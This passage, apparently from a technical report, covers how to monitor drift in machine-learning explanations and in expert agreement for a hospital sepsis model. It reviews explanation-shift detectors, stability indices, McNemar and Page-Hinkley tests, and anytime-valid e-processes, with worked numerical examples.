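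An alert doesn't identify the feature responsible. Its log entry gives only the overall score for each predicted label, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), which describes the system, argues that attribution changes can be an early signal of falling accuracy. That claim belongs in the next section, on detecting lapses.

AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* announces the same for Clarify and recommends running the open-source SHAP library on a schedule instead. The formula takes a few lines of code, so a hospital that builds its own monitor can also log each feature's change in size and sign.

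### Training a classifier to spot the change

A ranking of averages discards most of the information in thousands of explanations. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) uses much more of it by training a classifier to distinguish old explanations from new ones. Explanation shift is a statistical difference between the distributions of old and new explanations, and the detector measures it as follows.

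1. Explain the model's predictions on reference cases that come from the same population as the training data but that the model did not see in training.
2. Explain the same model's predictions on new cases.
3. Label the reference explanations 0 and the new ones 1.
4. Train a classifier on half of these explanations to predict the label from the attributions.
5. Measure its AUROC on the other half. A result near 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and a higher result indicates a shift.

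If the classifier is linear, its coefficients also show which features' attributions changed. Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from several parts of the United States. Explanations for California in 2018 were closest to the reference, and those for Puerto Rico were furthest from it, mainly because of the place-of-birth feature.

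Monitoring explanations instead of inputs can avoid some false alarms. If the hospital's laboratory recalibrates a test that the sepsis model ignores, the inputs change but the test's SHAP value stays at zero. Explanations can also reveal changes that don't show up in the predictions. Suppose June's patients have lower lactate but faster heart rates than January's, and the two differences cancel out in the predicted risks. The distribution of risks stays the same, but the SHAP values for lactate fall and those for heart rate rise.

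Mougan and colleagues compared the detector with other kinds of monitoring in two experiments. In simulated data, they gradually increased the correlation between two features without changing either feature's own distribution. In US income data, they trained models on people recorded as White and then added a growing share of people from another ethnic group. The table shows the correlation between each method's score and the size of the change, where 1 is ideal.

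| What the method monitors | Simulated correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Explanations, with NDCG | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, by distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
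| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

The explanation detector was consistently good and clearly better than NDCG, but its advantage over simpler monitoring was smaller. Testing each input separately worked just as well when a new group appeared, and the distance between prediction distributions came close in both experiments. The simulated result may understate how well input monitoring can work. The explanation detector was a logistic regression, which can't detect a change in correlation from raw inputs, so a more flexible input classifier might do better. These figures also don't include the false-alarm rate or the smallest change each method could detect.

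The detector's AUROC depends on both the model and the detector algorithm. For one shift in income data, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across combinations of the two. A hospital should therefore use the same detector throughout, and first run it on two random halves of the January patients to see what score to expect when nothing has changed.

A more serious limitation is that the method can't detect concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to the outcome, without recorded outcomes, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if early antibiotics make high lactate a weaker sign of sepsis, the model becomes less accurate, but its explanations stay the same because neither the readings nor the model has changed. With outcomes, one can train a second model on the new data and compare its explanations with the old model's. Mougan and colleagues did this in a simulation of concept drift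 and found that the SHAP values differed, although the distributions of inputs, outcomes and predictions looked the same.

### Why equally accurate models give different explanations

A second model can also differ from the first by chance. Suppose the sepsis model receives two blood-pressure readings that are almost always equal once they are put on the same scale. One training run gives a weight of 4 to the systolic reading and 0 to the mean arterial reading, a second run does the reverse, and a third gives each a weight of 2. The three models make almost the same predictions, but their SHAP scores differ, and each set of scores is faithful to its own model. Researchers call the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect.

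Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested which random choices in training cause these differences. They trained pools of 100 neural networks on the same data. Within each pool, they varied the initial weights, the order of the training data, which parts of the network were switched off at random during training (dropout), or all three. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the pool's best, using margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. When two of these networks gave the same answer to a case, they compared the networks' top features.

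On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally reduced overlap in top features more than changing the data order or dropout did. Changing everything at once had about the same effect as changing the initial weights alone. The pattern was weaker on two image datasets, but those used a different type of network, so the experiment can't show why. The results were consistent across four attribution methods. Apicella and colleagues caution that different attributions are not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms inside the networks.

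The networks' answers sometimes differed as well. In one image dataset, for as many as half of the test images, at least two of the similarly accurate networks gave different answers. A retrained model can therefore match its predecessor's accuracy while differing in both its answers and its reasons for individual cases.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* points out that sampling-based SHAP estimates differ from run to run, even for the same model and patient. The hospital can separate this noise from the effects of retraining by making three comparisons on the same 200 patients.

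| Comparison (illustrative) | Average overlap of top three features |
|---|---|
| Version 1, explained twice with different random seeds | 0.95 |
| Version 1 and a copy retrained on the same data from new initial weights | 0.72 |
| Version 1 and version 2 | 0.70 |

The overlap of 0.70 after the update is well below 0.95, but retraining on the same data had almost as large an effect, so the new data may have had little to do with the change. One retrained copy isn't enough to judge this. If ten copies had overlaps between 0.65 and 0.78, then 0.70 would be within the range expected from retraining alone, and 0.40 would be well below it.

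A change of this kind isn't necessarily a fault, but it can be harmful. The three blood-pressure models make the same predictions only while the two readings agree. If the device that supplies the mean arterial reading fails, the model that uses only the systolic reading is unaffected, but the other two make wrong predictions. If retraining shifts the model's reliance from lactate to the site code by chance, the change still matters to patients. The hospital should therefore look at which features changed as well as how much.

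Apicella and colleagues recommend recording the random settings for each part of training separately, because a single general seed may not be enough to reproduce a run. They also suggest averaging the attributions of several good models and reporting how much those models disagree. A hospital that does this should also explain the average of the models' predictions, because the averaged attributions may not describe any single model.

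### Unexpected changes in a series

Comparing explanations from two dates can't show whether a change is unusual for that model. To address this, Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral introduce the Temporal Consistency Index (TCI) in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* (2026). The index treats explanations as a time series and measures how predictable they are.

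For each period $t$, the software reduces the explanations to one number, $F_t$, such as the median SHAP score for lactate. It then forecasts that number from earlier periods:

$$\hat F_t = (1-\lambda)\hat F_{t-1} + \lambda F_{t-1} + \beta d_{t-1}, \qquad d_t = (1-\mu)d_{t-1} + \mu(F_t - F_{t-1})$$

The series starts with $\hat F_1 = F_1$ and $d_1 = 0$. The term $d_t$ tracks the recent trend. The settings $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\mu$ lie between 0 and 1 and control how strongly the forecast follows recent values and trends. The index compares each forecast error with the usual spread of the series, $s$:

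$$r_t = \frac{F_t - \hat F_t}{s}, \qquad \text{TCI} = 1 - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{r_t^2}{\tau^2 + r_t^2}$$

Here $s$ is the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the values from their own median), and $\tau$ sets how large an error must be to count heavily. The index ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most consistent. Each period's term in the sum is that period's contribution to the inconsistency.

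Ostrowski and colleagues tested the index on simulated data with two fixed models that stayed accurate (AUROC of at least 0.93 in all nine test windows). For the boosted-tree model's SHAP scores, inconsistency was low in windows where the data were stable and rose in those where the data's distribution changed. They also applied the index to automatically generated sentences, such as one stating that a feature lowers the prediction for around half of a certain group. The sentences' scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.98, although the models' accuracy barely changed. The index responded to the planted changes, but the experiment included no real data, model updates or expert judgements.

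The next table applies the index to invented monthly medians from the sepsis model, with $\lambda$, $\beta$, $\mu$ and $\tau$ all set to 1.

| Feature and monthly medians | TCI |
|---|---|
| Lactate: 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 1.00 |
| Lactate: 20, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15 | 0.94 |
| Lactate: 20, 21, 20, 19, 10, 10 | 0.35 |
| Site code: −4, −4, −4, −4, 24, 24 | 1.00 |

The index detects the sudden fall in the third row. But it gives the steady decline in the second row a high consistency score, because the forecast adjusts to the trend. A model could therefore gradually stop using lactate and still be rated consistent.

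The last row shows a flaw in the formula. The site code's median is −4 when most patients come from the main building and jumps to 24 when most come from the smaller site. More than half of the monthly values are identical, so $s$ is zero. Ostrowski and colleagues assign the maximum score when this happens because they assume the signal is constant, but here it changes. A hospital that uses the index should check for a real change before accepting such a score.

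Using the median can also hide changes. If the smaller site's share of patients rose from one in seven to three in seven, the site code's median would stay the same. The hospital could add the upper and lower quartiles as separate series. It should also take care when recalculating old results, because $s$ uses the whole series and each new month can change earlier scores.

### One index for several kinds of change

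Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), which applies one formula to several kinds of change:

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

The ERI index is based on $\Delta$, the average distance between explanations before and after a change. It is 1 if the explanations stay the same and approaches 0 as the distance grows. One variant of the index adds small amounts of noise to the input, and another adds redundant features. ERI-M compares explanations of the same case from two versions of a model, ERI-D compares average explanations from two populations, and ERI-T averages the distances between consecutive explanations in a sequence.

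The illustrative patient's SHAP scores went from 25 for lactate and 11 for heart rate in January to 9 and 27 in June. Each score moved by 16 points, so the straight-line distance is $\sqrt{16^2+16^2} \approx 22.6$ and ERI-M is 0.04. If the software records the same scores as probabilities (0.25 and 0.11, then 0.09 and 0.27), the distance is 0.226 and ERI-M is 0.82. The same change in explanations therefore looks like a collapse on the first scale and only a moderate change on the second.

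Cosine distance avoids this problem because it depends on the direction of the list of scores and not on its magnitude, so it gives 0.75 in either unit. Sengupta and colleagues report that explanation methods ranked in almost the same order under three distance measures (rank correlations of at least 0.92). This result supports using the index to compare methods under fixed conditions, but a hospital that applies a threshold still has to specify the distance measure and the units.

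ERI-D can also miss changes that cancel out. If an explanation method gives lactate 10 more points for half the patients and 10 fewer for the other half, the average explanation stays the same and ERI-D is 1.

Sengupta and colleagues tested the index on brain recordings, activity-sensor data and Norwegian electricity demand. The table shows their published distances converted to ERI-M. The models differ between successive stages of training.

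| Explanation method | Brain recordings | Activity sensors | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| SHAP | 0.54 | invalid | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Permutation importance | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Random attributions | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

ERI-M did not separate random attributions from real explanations. Random attributions had the highest score on two of the three datasets and the second highest valid score on the other. SHAP's result on the activity data is invalid because the published distance is −0.29, and a distance can't be negative. The index did identify random attributions when the researchers added noise to the inputs, because they were very unstable in that test.

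The evidence is also weak for the paper's claim that methods based on statistical dependence are the most reliable. One such method, MCIR, has a distance of zero by construction, and the figures for two others are dependence scores, not measured changes. Those results can't be compared with the distances for SHAP or integrated gradients.

### An explainer that always gives the same answer

Suppose a fault in the hospital's software makes it show one stored explanation, "lactate 25, heart rate 11", for every patient and every version of the model. The distance between any two explanations is then zero, so ERI is 1. The monthly series is constant, so TCI is 1 by definition. NDCG is also 1, and the explanation-shift detector can do no better than chance because the old and new explanations are identical.

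Sengupta and colleagues ran this test on their own index. They measured stability over time and checked usefulness by building a simple predictor from each explainer's top features. The table gives the share of variation in the outcome that each predictor explained.

| Explainer | ERI-T | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.21 | 87% |
| The same constant for every case | 1.00 | 0% |
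| Average attribution for every case | 1.00 | 23% |

The most useful explainer of the three was by far the least stable, so Sengupta and colleagues recommend combining ERI with a test of usefulness. For the hospital, it would be better to combine ERI with a removal test, which checks the explanation against the model now running. A removal test is also necessary when explanations do vary between patients, because feature rankings can stay similar while the fidelity score falls, as happened with Ozechi's fraud detector.

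Sengupta and colleagues still call stability necessary for a useful explanation, though only across small updates that preserve performance. Stability is necessary when the model's reasoning hasn't changed, such as when the explanation software is rerun. But if version 2 relies on heart rate where version 1 relied on lactate, a faithful explanation has to change. Limiting the requirement to small updates that preserve performance may not rule this out, because experiments by Apicella and colleagues suggest that equally accurate networks may rely on different features.

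### Penalising change during training

Some researchers have tried to prevent explanations from changing in the first place. An early example comes from continual learning, in which a model learns a sequence of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. A common remedy is replay, which stores a few old examples and trains on them again alongside the new data. Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, also stored the explanation for each old example, in the form of a saliency map that shows which parts of an image influenced the answer. They then penalised the model for departing from it:

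$$L_{\text{RRR}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert E(f_\theta, x) - \hat s \rVert_1\bigr]$$

The stored map is $\hat s$, the current model's map for the same image is $E(f_\theta, x)$, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between them, averaged over the stored images. Training minimises this penalty together with the usual loss for wrong answers. The best-performing maps were only 7 by 7 values, so storing them took little memory.

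The penalty raised accuracy by 2% to 4% on one standard set of photographs and by 3% to 6% on another, across several continual-learning methods. Ebrahimi and colleagues checked the explanations on models taught to recognise 200 kinds of bird in 11 stages. They used the Pointing Game, which measures how often the map's highest point falls on the bird.

| Training method | On the bird, after the last stage | Change since each stage was first learned |
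|---|---|---|
| Replay | 54.0% | −17.4 points |
| Replay with penalty | 58.5% | −15.6 points |
| TOPIC (a more advanced method) | 72.7% | −0.9 points |
| TOPIC with penalty | 74.2% | −2.1 points |

Both methods ended with better explanations when they used the penalty. But TOPIC's explanations declined slightly more over time with the penalty than without it, and ended better only because they had started better.

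These experiments suited the penalty because the bird's position in an old photograph doesn't change, so the original evidence remains correct. In a hospital, January's explanation may need to change. If version 1 relied on the site code, the penalty would make version 2 more likely to rely on it too. If treatment had changed what lactate predicts, the model would adjust more slowly under the penalty. The hospital could reduce these risks by storing only explanations that have passed a fidelity test and that experts still endorse, and removing them when the medical evidence changes.

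Training a model to keep its explanations stable also makes their stability less useful for monitoring. The earlier experiments with clothing images showed that training can change explanations more than it changes the model's behaviour, and a penalty on saliency drift could have the same effect. A low drift score after such training might show only that the penalty had made the saliency maps more stable, so the hospital would need to test how much the model relies on its inputs by changing them.

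## Detecting that agreement with experts has lapsed

A drop in the agreement score may be due to chance, to a change in the patients, or to explanations that experts would no longer endorse. The hospital has to decide how large a drop matters and collect enough judgements to detect a drop of that size before it can tell these causes apart.

### What counts as a lapse

A lapse is a sustained fall in expert agreement that exceeds a set tolerance. The hospital has to specify in advance the tolerance, how long the fall must last, and which groups of patients to measure it in. For example, it might declare a lapse when agreement is more than 5 percentage points below its January level in two consecutive monthly assessments, either overall or at one of its two sites.

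The tolerance separates a lapse from an ordinary change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats model errors similarly. Its alarm is meant for excessive rises above a nominal level of risk, and its test limits how often the alarm sounds without a harmful shift. The hospital should set its tolerance before it sees any scores, because otherwise someone who wants to keep a new version could decide that the fall in the score was acceptable. The tolerance should also exceed ordinary noise. If rerunning the explanation software and asking the same doctors again moves the score by 3 points, a tolerance of 2 would mostly detect noise.

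Each version should be compared with the January baseline, not just with the previous version. If the baseline moved with each update, six updates that each lowered agreement by 4 points would all pass a 5-point tolerance, even though agreement would have fallen by 24 points in total.

Each group needs its own tolerance because an average can hide a fall in one group's agreement with experts. The smaller site admits one patient in seven, so a 30-point fall in agreement there lowers the overall score by only about 4 points.

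Instead of a fixed tolerance, a hospital could use one that depends on how much its experts disagree. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe such a rule at Netflix, where a language model checks short explanations of why the service recommends a title. Each week at least three people rate a sample of about 300 explanations, and the majority view serves as the reference. Staff then score the model and each rater against that majority, and the model must satisfy

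$$M(\text{model}) \ge \text{mean}(M(\text{raters})) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(\text{raters}))$$

where $M$ is one of three measures of agreement. In a week of difficult cases, the raters disagree more and the bar drops, so the model isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard.

Careless rating also lowers the bar. If three raters score 0.86, 0.90 and 0.94, the bar is 0.82. If they score 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the bar falls to 0.50, and a model that had become much worse could still pass. A hospital that adopts this rule should therefore set a minimum score that applies however much the raters disagree.

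### A fixed panel and a rotating sample

A reference panel is a fixed set of cases with expert judgements. For each model version, the hospital generates new explanations of these cases and scores them again. Because the panel stays fixed, changes in the scores reflect changes in the model and its explanations. If the experts marked or ranked features, reusing the panel takes little extra work because software can compare new explanations with the stored answers. If they rated finished explanations instead, they have to rate the new explanations for each version.

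A panel can't detect changes in the patients. If the hospital opens a ward for the elderly but doesn't change the model, the panel's score will stay the same, apart from noise in the explanations, even if doctors reject most explanations on the new ward. To detect this, the hospital also needs experts to judge a rotating sample of recent cases each month.

The rotating sample also has weaknesses. With 100 cases and 80% agreement, its 95% interval is about ±8 percentage points. An unusually easy month of cases can hide a fall in agreement caused by an update, and changes in the doctors' opinions also affect the score. The sample may miss rare kinds of patient, whereas the hospital can deliberately include them in the panel.

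Netflix's weekly sample is a useful model for the rotating sample. Kong and colleagues draw fixed proportions from explanations that the system accepted at once, accepted after revision, or dropped, so the weeks are comparable. They take extra cases from newly added titles, where they expect change to appear first, and apply the tolerance to those titles separately. The hospital could do the same with a new ward, provided it reweights the results before reporting an overall average.

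During a five-week trial, Netflix's model never fell below the threshold, but the reviewers found problems that the scores did not reflect. For example, some comparisons were between stand-up specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultural contexts. The hospital's doctors should therefore be able to write comments as well as mark features.

Netflix adds each week's ratings to the data it uses to tune the checking model. The hospital could reuse its rotating sample in a similar way, but it should keep the reference panel out of training and tuning. Otherwise a new version could score well on the panel because its developers had fitted it to those 200 patients.

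### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the hospital explains its 200 panel cases with version 1 of the sepsis model and then with version 2. An explanation counts as agreeing with the experts if it shares at least two of its top three features with theirs. Agreement falls from 160 cases to 144, or from 80% to 72%.

| | Version 2 agrees | Version 2 disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 agrees | 130 | 30 lost |
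| Version 1 disagrees | 14 gained | 26 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 44 cases on which the versions differ. The other 156 give no information about which version agrees more. If the update had made no difference to the overall rate, losses and gains would be equally likely. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains,

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{30-14}{\sqrt{44}} \approx 2.41$$

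A difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time.

Someone who treated the two sets of results as independent samples would calculate

$$z = \frac{0.80-0.72}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.80\times0.20}{200}+\dfrac{0.72\times0.28}{200}}} \approx 1.88$$

The corresponding probability is 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. This calculation treats differences between easy and hard patients as noise, although both versions were tested on the same patients.

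Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, using a 5% limit on the false positive rate. The exact version, which textbooks often recommend for small samples, was too cautious. Its false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it missed more real differences. The simple formula above sometimes exceeded the limit, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p version, which they recommend, never exceeded it. This version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. For the hospital's 30 losses and 14 gains, the exact p-value is 0.023 and the mid-p value is 0.016.

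A statistically significant fall in agreement may still be smaller than the tolerance. The 95% interval for the hospital's fall runs from about 1.6 to 14.4 points, so the hospital can be fairly confident that agreement fell, but not that it fell by more than the 5-point tolerance. Acting on the estimate of 8 points makes sense because the first response to an alarm is an investigation. The hospital might require stronger evidence before withdrawing the model.

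### How many cases a panel needs

A panel that is too small will often miss a real lapse. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time:

$$\text{MDE} = (1.960 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{disc}}}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases and $p_{\text{disc}}$ is the share on which the two versions differ. In the audit's example, two systems differed on 35 of 200 questions, so the smallest detectable difference was 8.3 points. The hospital's versions differ on 44 of 200 cases, which raises the smallest detectable difference to 9.3 points. If version 2 really agrees 8 points less often, a panel of this size would detect it only about two times in three.

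*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reverses this calculation to find how many cases are needed to detect a given difference. With a similar rate of disagreement between versions, the hospital needs about 260 cases for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point fall, and about 680 for the same chance of detecting a 5-point fall. A hospital with 200 cases and a 5-point tolerance therefore has to enlarge the panel or accept that it will miss many small lapses.

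Kotawala also found that several common sample-size calculators make this number easy to get wrong. They are designed for independent samples, and users may try to adapt the answer by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the paired results. This can give half the correct number, which for the hospital would mean using 131 cases instead of 262 to detect the 8-point fall.

Falls in agreement are harder to detect at the smaller site. If cases are allocated by each site's share of patients, that site contributes 29 of the 200, and the panel can reliably detect only falls of about 24 points or more there. With 100 cases from that site, it could detect falls as small as 13 points.

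These calculations require the cases to be independent, but each doctor may have judged several. Kotawala corrects for this by dividing the number of cases by $1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}$, where $m$ is the average number of cases in a group and ICC measures how similar the results are within a group. Suppose 20 doctors each judged ten of the hospital's cases, and the changes in agreement have an ICC of 0.05 when grouped by doctor. The divisor is 1.45, so the 200 cases count as about 138 independent ones, and $z$ falls from 2.41 to 2.00.

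### Testing every month

A hospital that tests often enough will eventually get a false alarm. If it runs twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

The figure would be different if the tests were related, for example because each compared a new sample with the same January results.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the planned tests, so each of the twelve would need a p-value below about 0.4%. The hospital's result of $z = 2.41$ would no longer be significant, because the new threshold is about 2.87. The hospital would need about 1.75 times as many cases to keep the same chance of detecting a real fall.

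Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It suits a hospital that tests several groups of patients on the same day, but it can't be used for monthly alarms because it needs all the p-values at once.

Requiring significant results two months in a row also cuts the chance of a false alarm over the year, from 46% to about 2.6% if the tests are independent. But if each test has a two-in-three chance of detecting a real fall, both tests in a given pair of months will detect it only 44% of the time. The rule also delays any alarm by at least a month.

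None of these methods suits indefinite monitoring, where the number of tests isn't known in advance. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that several popular drift detectors have the same problem. One of them, ADWIN, controls false alarms within each window of data, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows as windows accumulate.

### The Page-Hinkley detector

Testing each month separately can miss a moderate fall in agreement that persists. The Page-Hinkley detector instead accumulates evidence across months. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces it to control charts that Page proposed in 1954 and Hinkley later studied. Factories use these charts to detect changes in a process.

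The usual version detects a rise, so the hospital would track disagreement with experts. *NOMAD* (2025) gives the formula

$$m_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t - \bar{x}_t - \delta), \qquad \text{alarm if } m_T - \min_{t\le T} m_t > \lambda$$

where $x_t$ is the latest value and $\bar{x}_t$ is the average so far. The setting $\delta$ makes the detector ignore small rises, and $\lambda$ sets how much evidence it needs. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer false alarms but slower detection.

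Suppose disagreement in the rotating sample is 20%, 22%, 19%, 21% and 18% in the first five months and then rises to 28%. The hospital sets $\delta$ to 2 points and $\lambda$ to 10.

| Month | Disagreement | Average so far | Added to the total | Total above its lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 20.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 28 | 21.3 | +4.7 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 28 | 22.3 | +3.7 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 28 | 23.0 | +3.0 | 11.4 (alarm) |

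The amount added shrinks each month because the higher values also raise the average. A slow decline is harder to detect. If disagreement rose by 1 point a month from 20%, the alarm would sound only in month 11, after a rise of 10 points. With a fixed January baseline of 20% instead of the running average, it would sound in month 8. The alarm for the sudden rise would sound in month 7. A fixed baseline also matches the definition of a lapse as a fall in agreement from the January level.

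The choice of settings should allow for chance variation in the score. With 100 new cases a month and a true rate of 20%, the monthly figure has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. At these settings and with a fixed baseline, the average wait for a false alarm is between five and six years, according to a standard approximation.

The hospital can also choose $\delta$ and $\lambda$ by experiment. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) set them by running the detector on 20 series in which nothing had changed, separate from those used to evaluate it. The detector ran on averages of 100 readings, and it raised about ten times as many alarms when it ran on single readings, which were correlated with one another. Repeated alerts from the same patient could have a similar effect at the hospital, which is a good reason to monitor monthly averages.

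*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, notes that the detector responds only to changes in the average and may react slowly to a large, sudden one. The detector could therefore miss an update that improved most explanations but made a few much worse. The hospital should run a separate detector for each site and another for the share of explanations that have nothing in common with the experts' list.

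### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

Anytime-valid tests let a hospital check the results as often as it likes and stop whenever it chooses. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes two forms. E-processes measure evidence against a hypothesis, and confidence sequences are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them.

*PACE* (2026) uses a simple e-process to decide whether to accept a change to an AI agent. The method resembles a series of bets, and the hospital could adapt it as follows. It keeps version 1 running in the background and explains each new sampled case with both versions. It ignores cases on which both agree with the experts or neither does. Starting from a stake of $E = 1$, it updates the stake after each remaining case:

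$$E \leftarrow E\,\bigl(1 + \lambda(2w - 1)\bigr)$$

Here $w$ is 1 if only version 1 agrees with the experts and 0 if only version 2 does. The hospital fixes $\lambda$, the fraction it bets, before it starts (this $\lambda$ is not the Page-Hinkley threshold). If $\lambda$ is 0.3, each loss of agreement multiplies the stake by 1.3, and each gain multiplies it by 0.7.

If losses and gains are equally likely, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore raise an alarm at 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole life of the test.

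With 30 losses and 14 gains, the stake is $1.3^{30} \times 0.7^{14} \approx 17.8$, which is too low to raise an alarm. Even the best value of $\lambda$, chosen with hindsight, would give only 19.6. The same data were significant under McNemar's test, but its 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single test planned in advance. Kotawala found that constant checking roughly doubled the number of test questions needed to separate language models on one large benchmark.

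This comparison detects only harm from the update. If new patients or a change in medical opinion lowered both versions' agreement with experts equally, losses and gains would stay balanced and the stake would not grow. The hospital therefore also needs to track the overall level of agreement, for example with the Page-Hinkley test.

### Finding the cause

If agreement was 80% on the January panel but 66% on new cases in June, the hospital can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

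1. Explain the same cases with the same model several times, using different random seeds. This measures the noise in the explanations. If the explanation software or its background data has changed since January, the hospital should also compare the old and new settings.
2. Explain the same panel cases with the old and new models. A difference larger than the noise comes from the update.
3. Explain old and new cases with the same model. A difference here suggests that the patients have changed.
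4. Ask experts to rate old explanations again without telling them which are old. If they now reject explanations they used to endorse, the experts have changed.

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 on the panel, two random seeds | 80% agreement | 79% agreement |
| Panel, version 1 and version 2 | 80% agreement | 72% agreement |
| Version 2, panel and June's new cases | 72% agreement | 66% agreement |
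| Version 1's explanations, rated in January and June | 84% endorsed | 83% endorsed |

In this example, the update accounts for about 8 of the 14 points and the new patients for about 6. The split could differ if the hospital compared the patients first and the models second, as it did for changes in SHAP scores.

The third comparison depends on the fourth, because June's experts judged the new cases and January's experts judged the panel. If the share of old explanations endorsed by June's experts had fallen to 70%, changed opinions could explain some or all of the 6-point difference.

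For the blind rating, the hospital should mix old and new explanations, use the same layout for both, and remove dates and version numbers. It should also pick the old explanations at random. If it re-rated only those with the lowest scores, many would score higher the second time just because their first scores were low by chance.

If experts have marked or ranked the panel's features, software can make the first two comparisons without new judgements, so the hospital should start with those. Only the last comparison always requires more of the experts' time.

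Ozechi used a similar design to separate the effects of retraining and drift on the fraud detectors described earlier. But each retrained model had learned from only a sixth as many transactions as the fixed one. Ozechi argues that sample size did not cause the decline in fraud detection, since both kinds of model declined at similar rates. Hospital updates may also change several things at once, such as the training data and the list of inputs. The second comparison would then show that the update was the cause, but not which part of it.

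The right response depends on the cause. If an update was harmful, the hospital can go back to the old version while it investigates, provided that version is still safe for current patients. If the patients have changed, it should test fidelity on the new cases before concluding that the model is at fault. If the experts have changed, it should add a new dated reference. At Netflix, staff revise the written guidelines when reviewers keep finding the same problem, and the new guidelines apply to both the human raters and the checking model. This keeps the raters and the checking model consistent, but the score could stay high across a revision even if the standard for a good explanation had changed a lot.

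### Whether explanations change before a model fails

Expert judgements are slow to collect, so an automatic early warning would be useful. The paper describing Amazon's monitoring tool suggested that changes in attributions could be an early sign of falling accuracy. Two studies from September and October 2026 tested whether explanations can reveal that a model is failing, but neither measured expert agreement. An alarm based on attributions would therefore be a reason to collect expert judgements, but would not show that agreement had lapsed.

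In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (October 2026), Szandala and Raczkowski studied models that classify graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by links. The explanation method scores each link by its importance to the model. In their simulations, the model could recognise most positive graphs from either of two patterns of links, A or B. The researchers gradually damaged the graphs and measured whether the explanations changed before the model's predictions became unreliable.

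Reliability was measured with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers designed to include the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. Harm began when the actual rate dropped. The lead is the number of time steps from the explanation alarm to the start of harm, so a negative lead means the alarm came after harm began.

Szandala and Raczkowski's main monitor, the mass channel, tracked the loss of importance from the kinds of link that mattered most at the start. A second monitor, the distributional channel, tracked how importance moved between kinds of link. Both used Page-Hinkley detectors. The researchers registered predictions for six kinds of change, or regimes, before the experiment, then ran each regime with 30 random seeds. They also ran a separate control in which the input distribution changed but the patterns did not.

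| Change | Mass channel, median lead | Both channels, median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern A gradually thins out | 9 steps | 14.5 steps |
| A's nodes disappear gradually | 13 steps | 13 steps |
| A's links gradually move to new nodes | −14 steps | 8.5 steps |
| A's nodes disappear while other links appear | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| A and B collapse suddenly | −1 step | 0 steps |
| Harmless extra links | no alarm in 30 runs | 1 alarm in 10 held-out runs |
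| Harmful covariate shift (control) | no alarm in 30 runs | alarm in 29 of 30 runs |

With both channels, the median lead was 8 to 14.5 steps under gradual change and zero under sudden failure. Szandala and Raczkowski added the distributional channel after seeing the mass channel alone fail in one of the four gradual regimes, and they describe the result as a recovered failure rather than a confirmed prediction.

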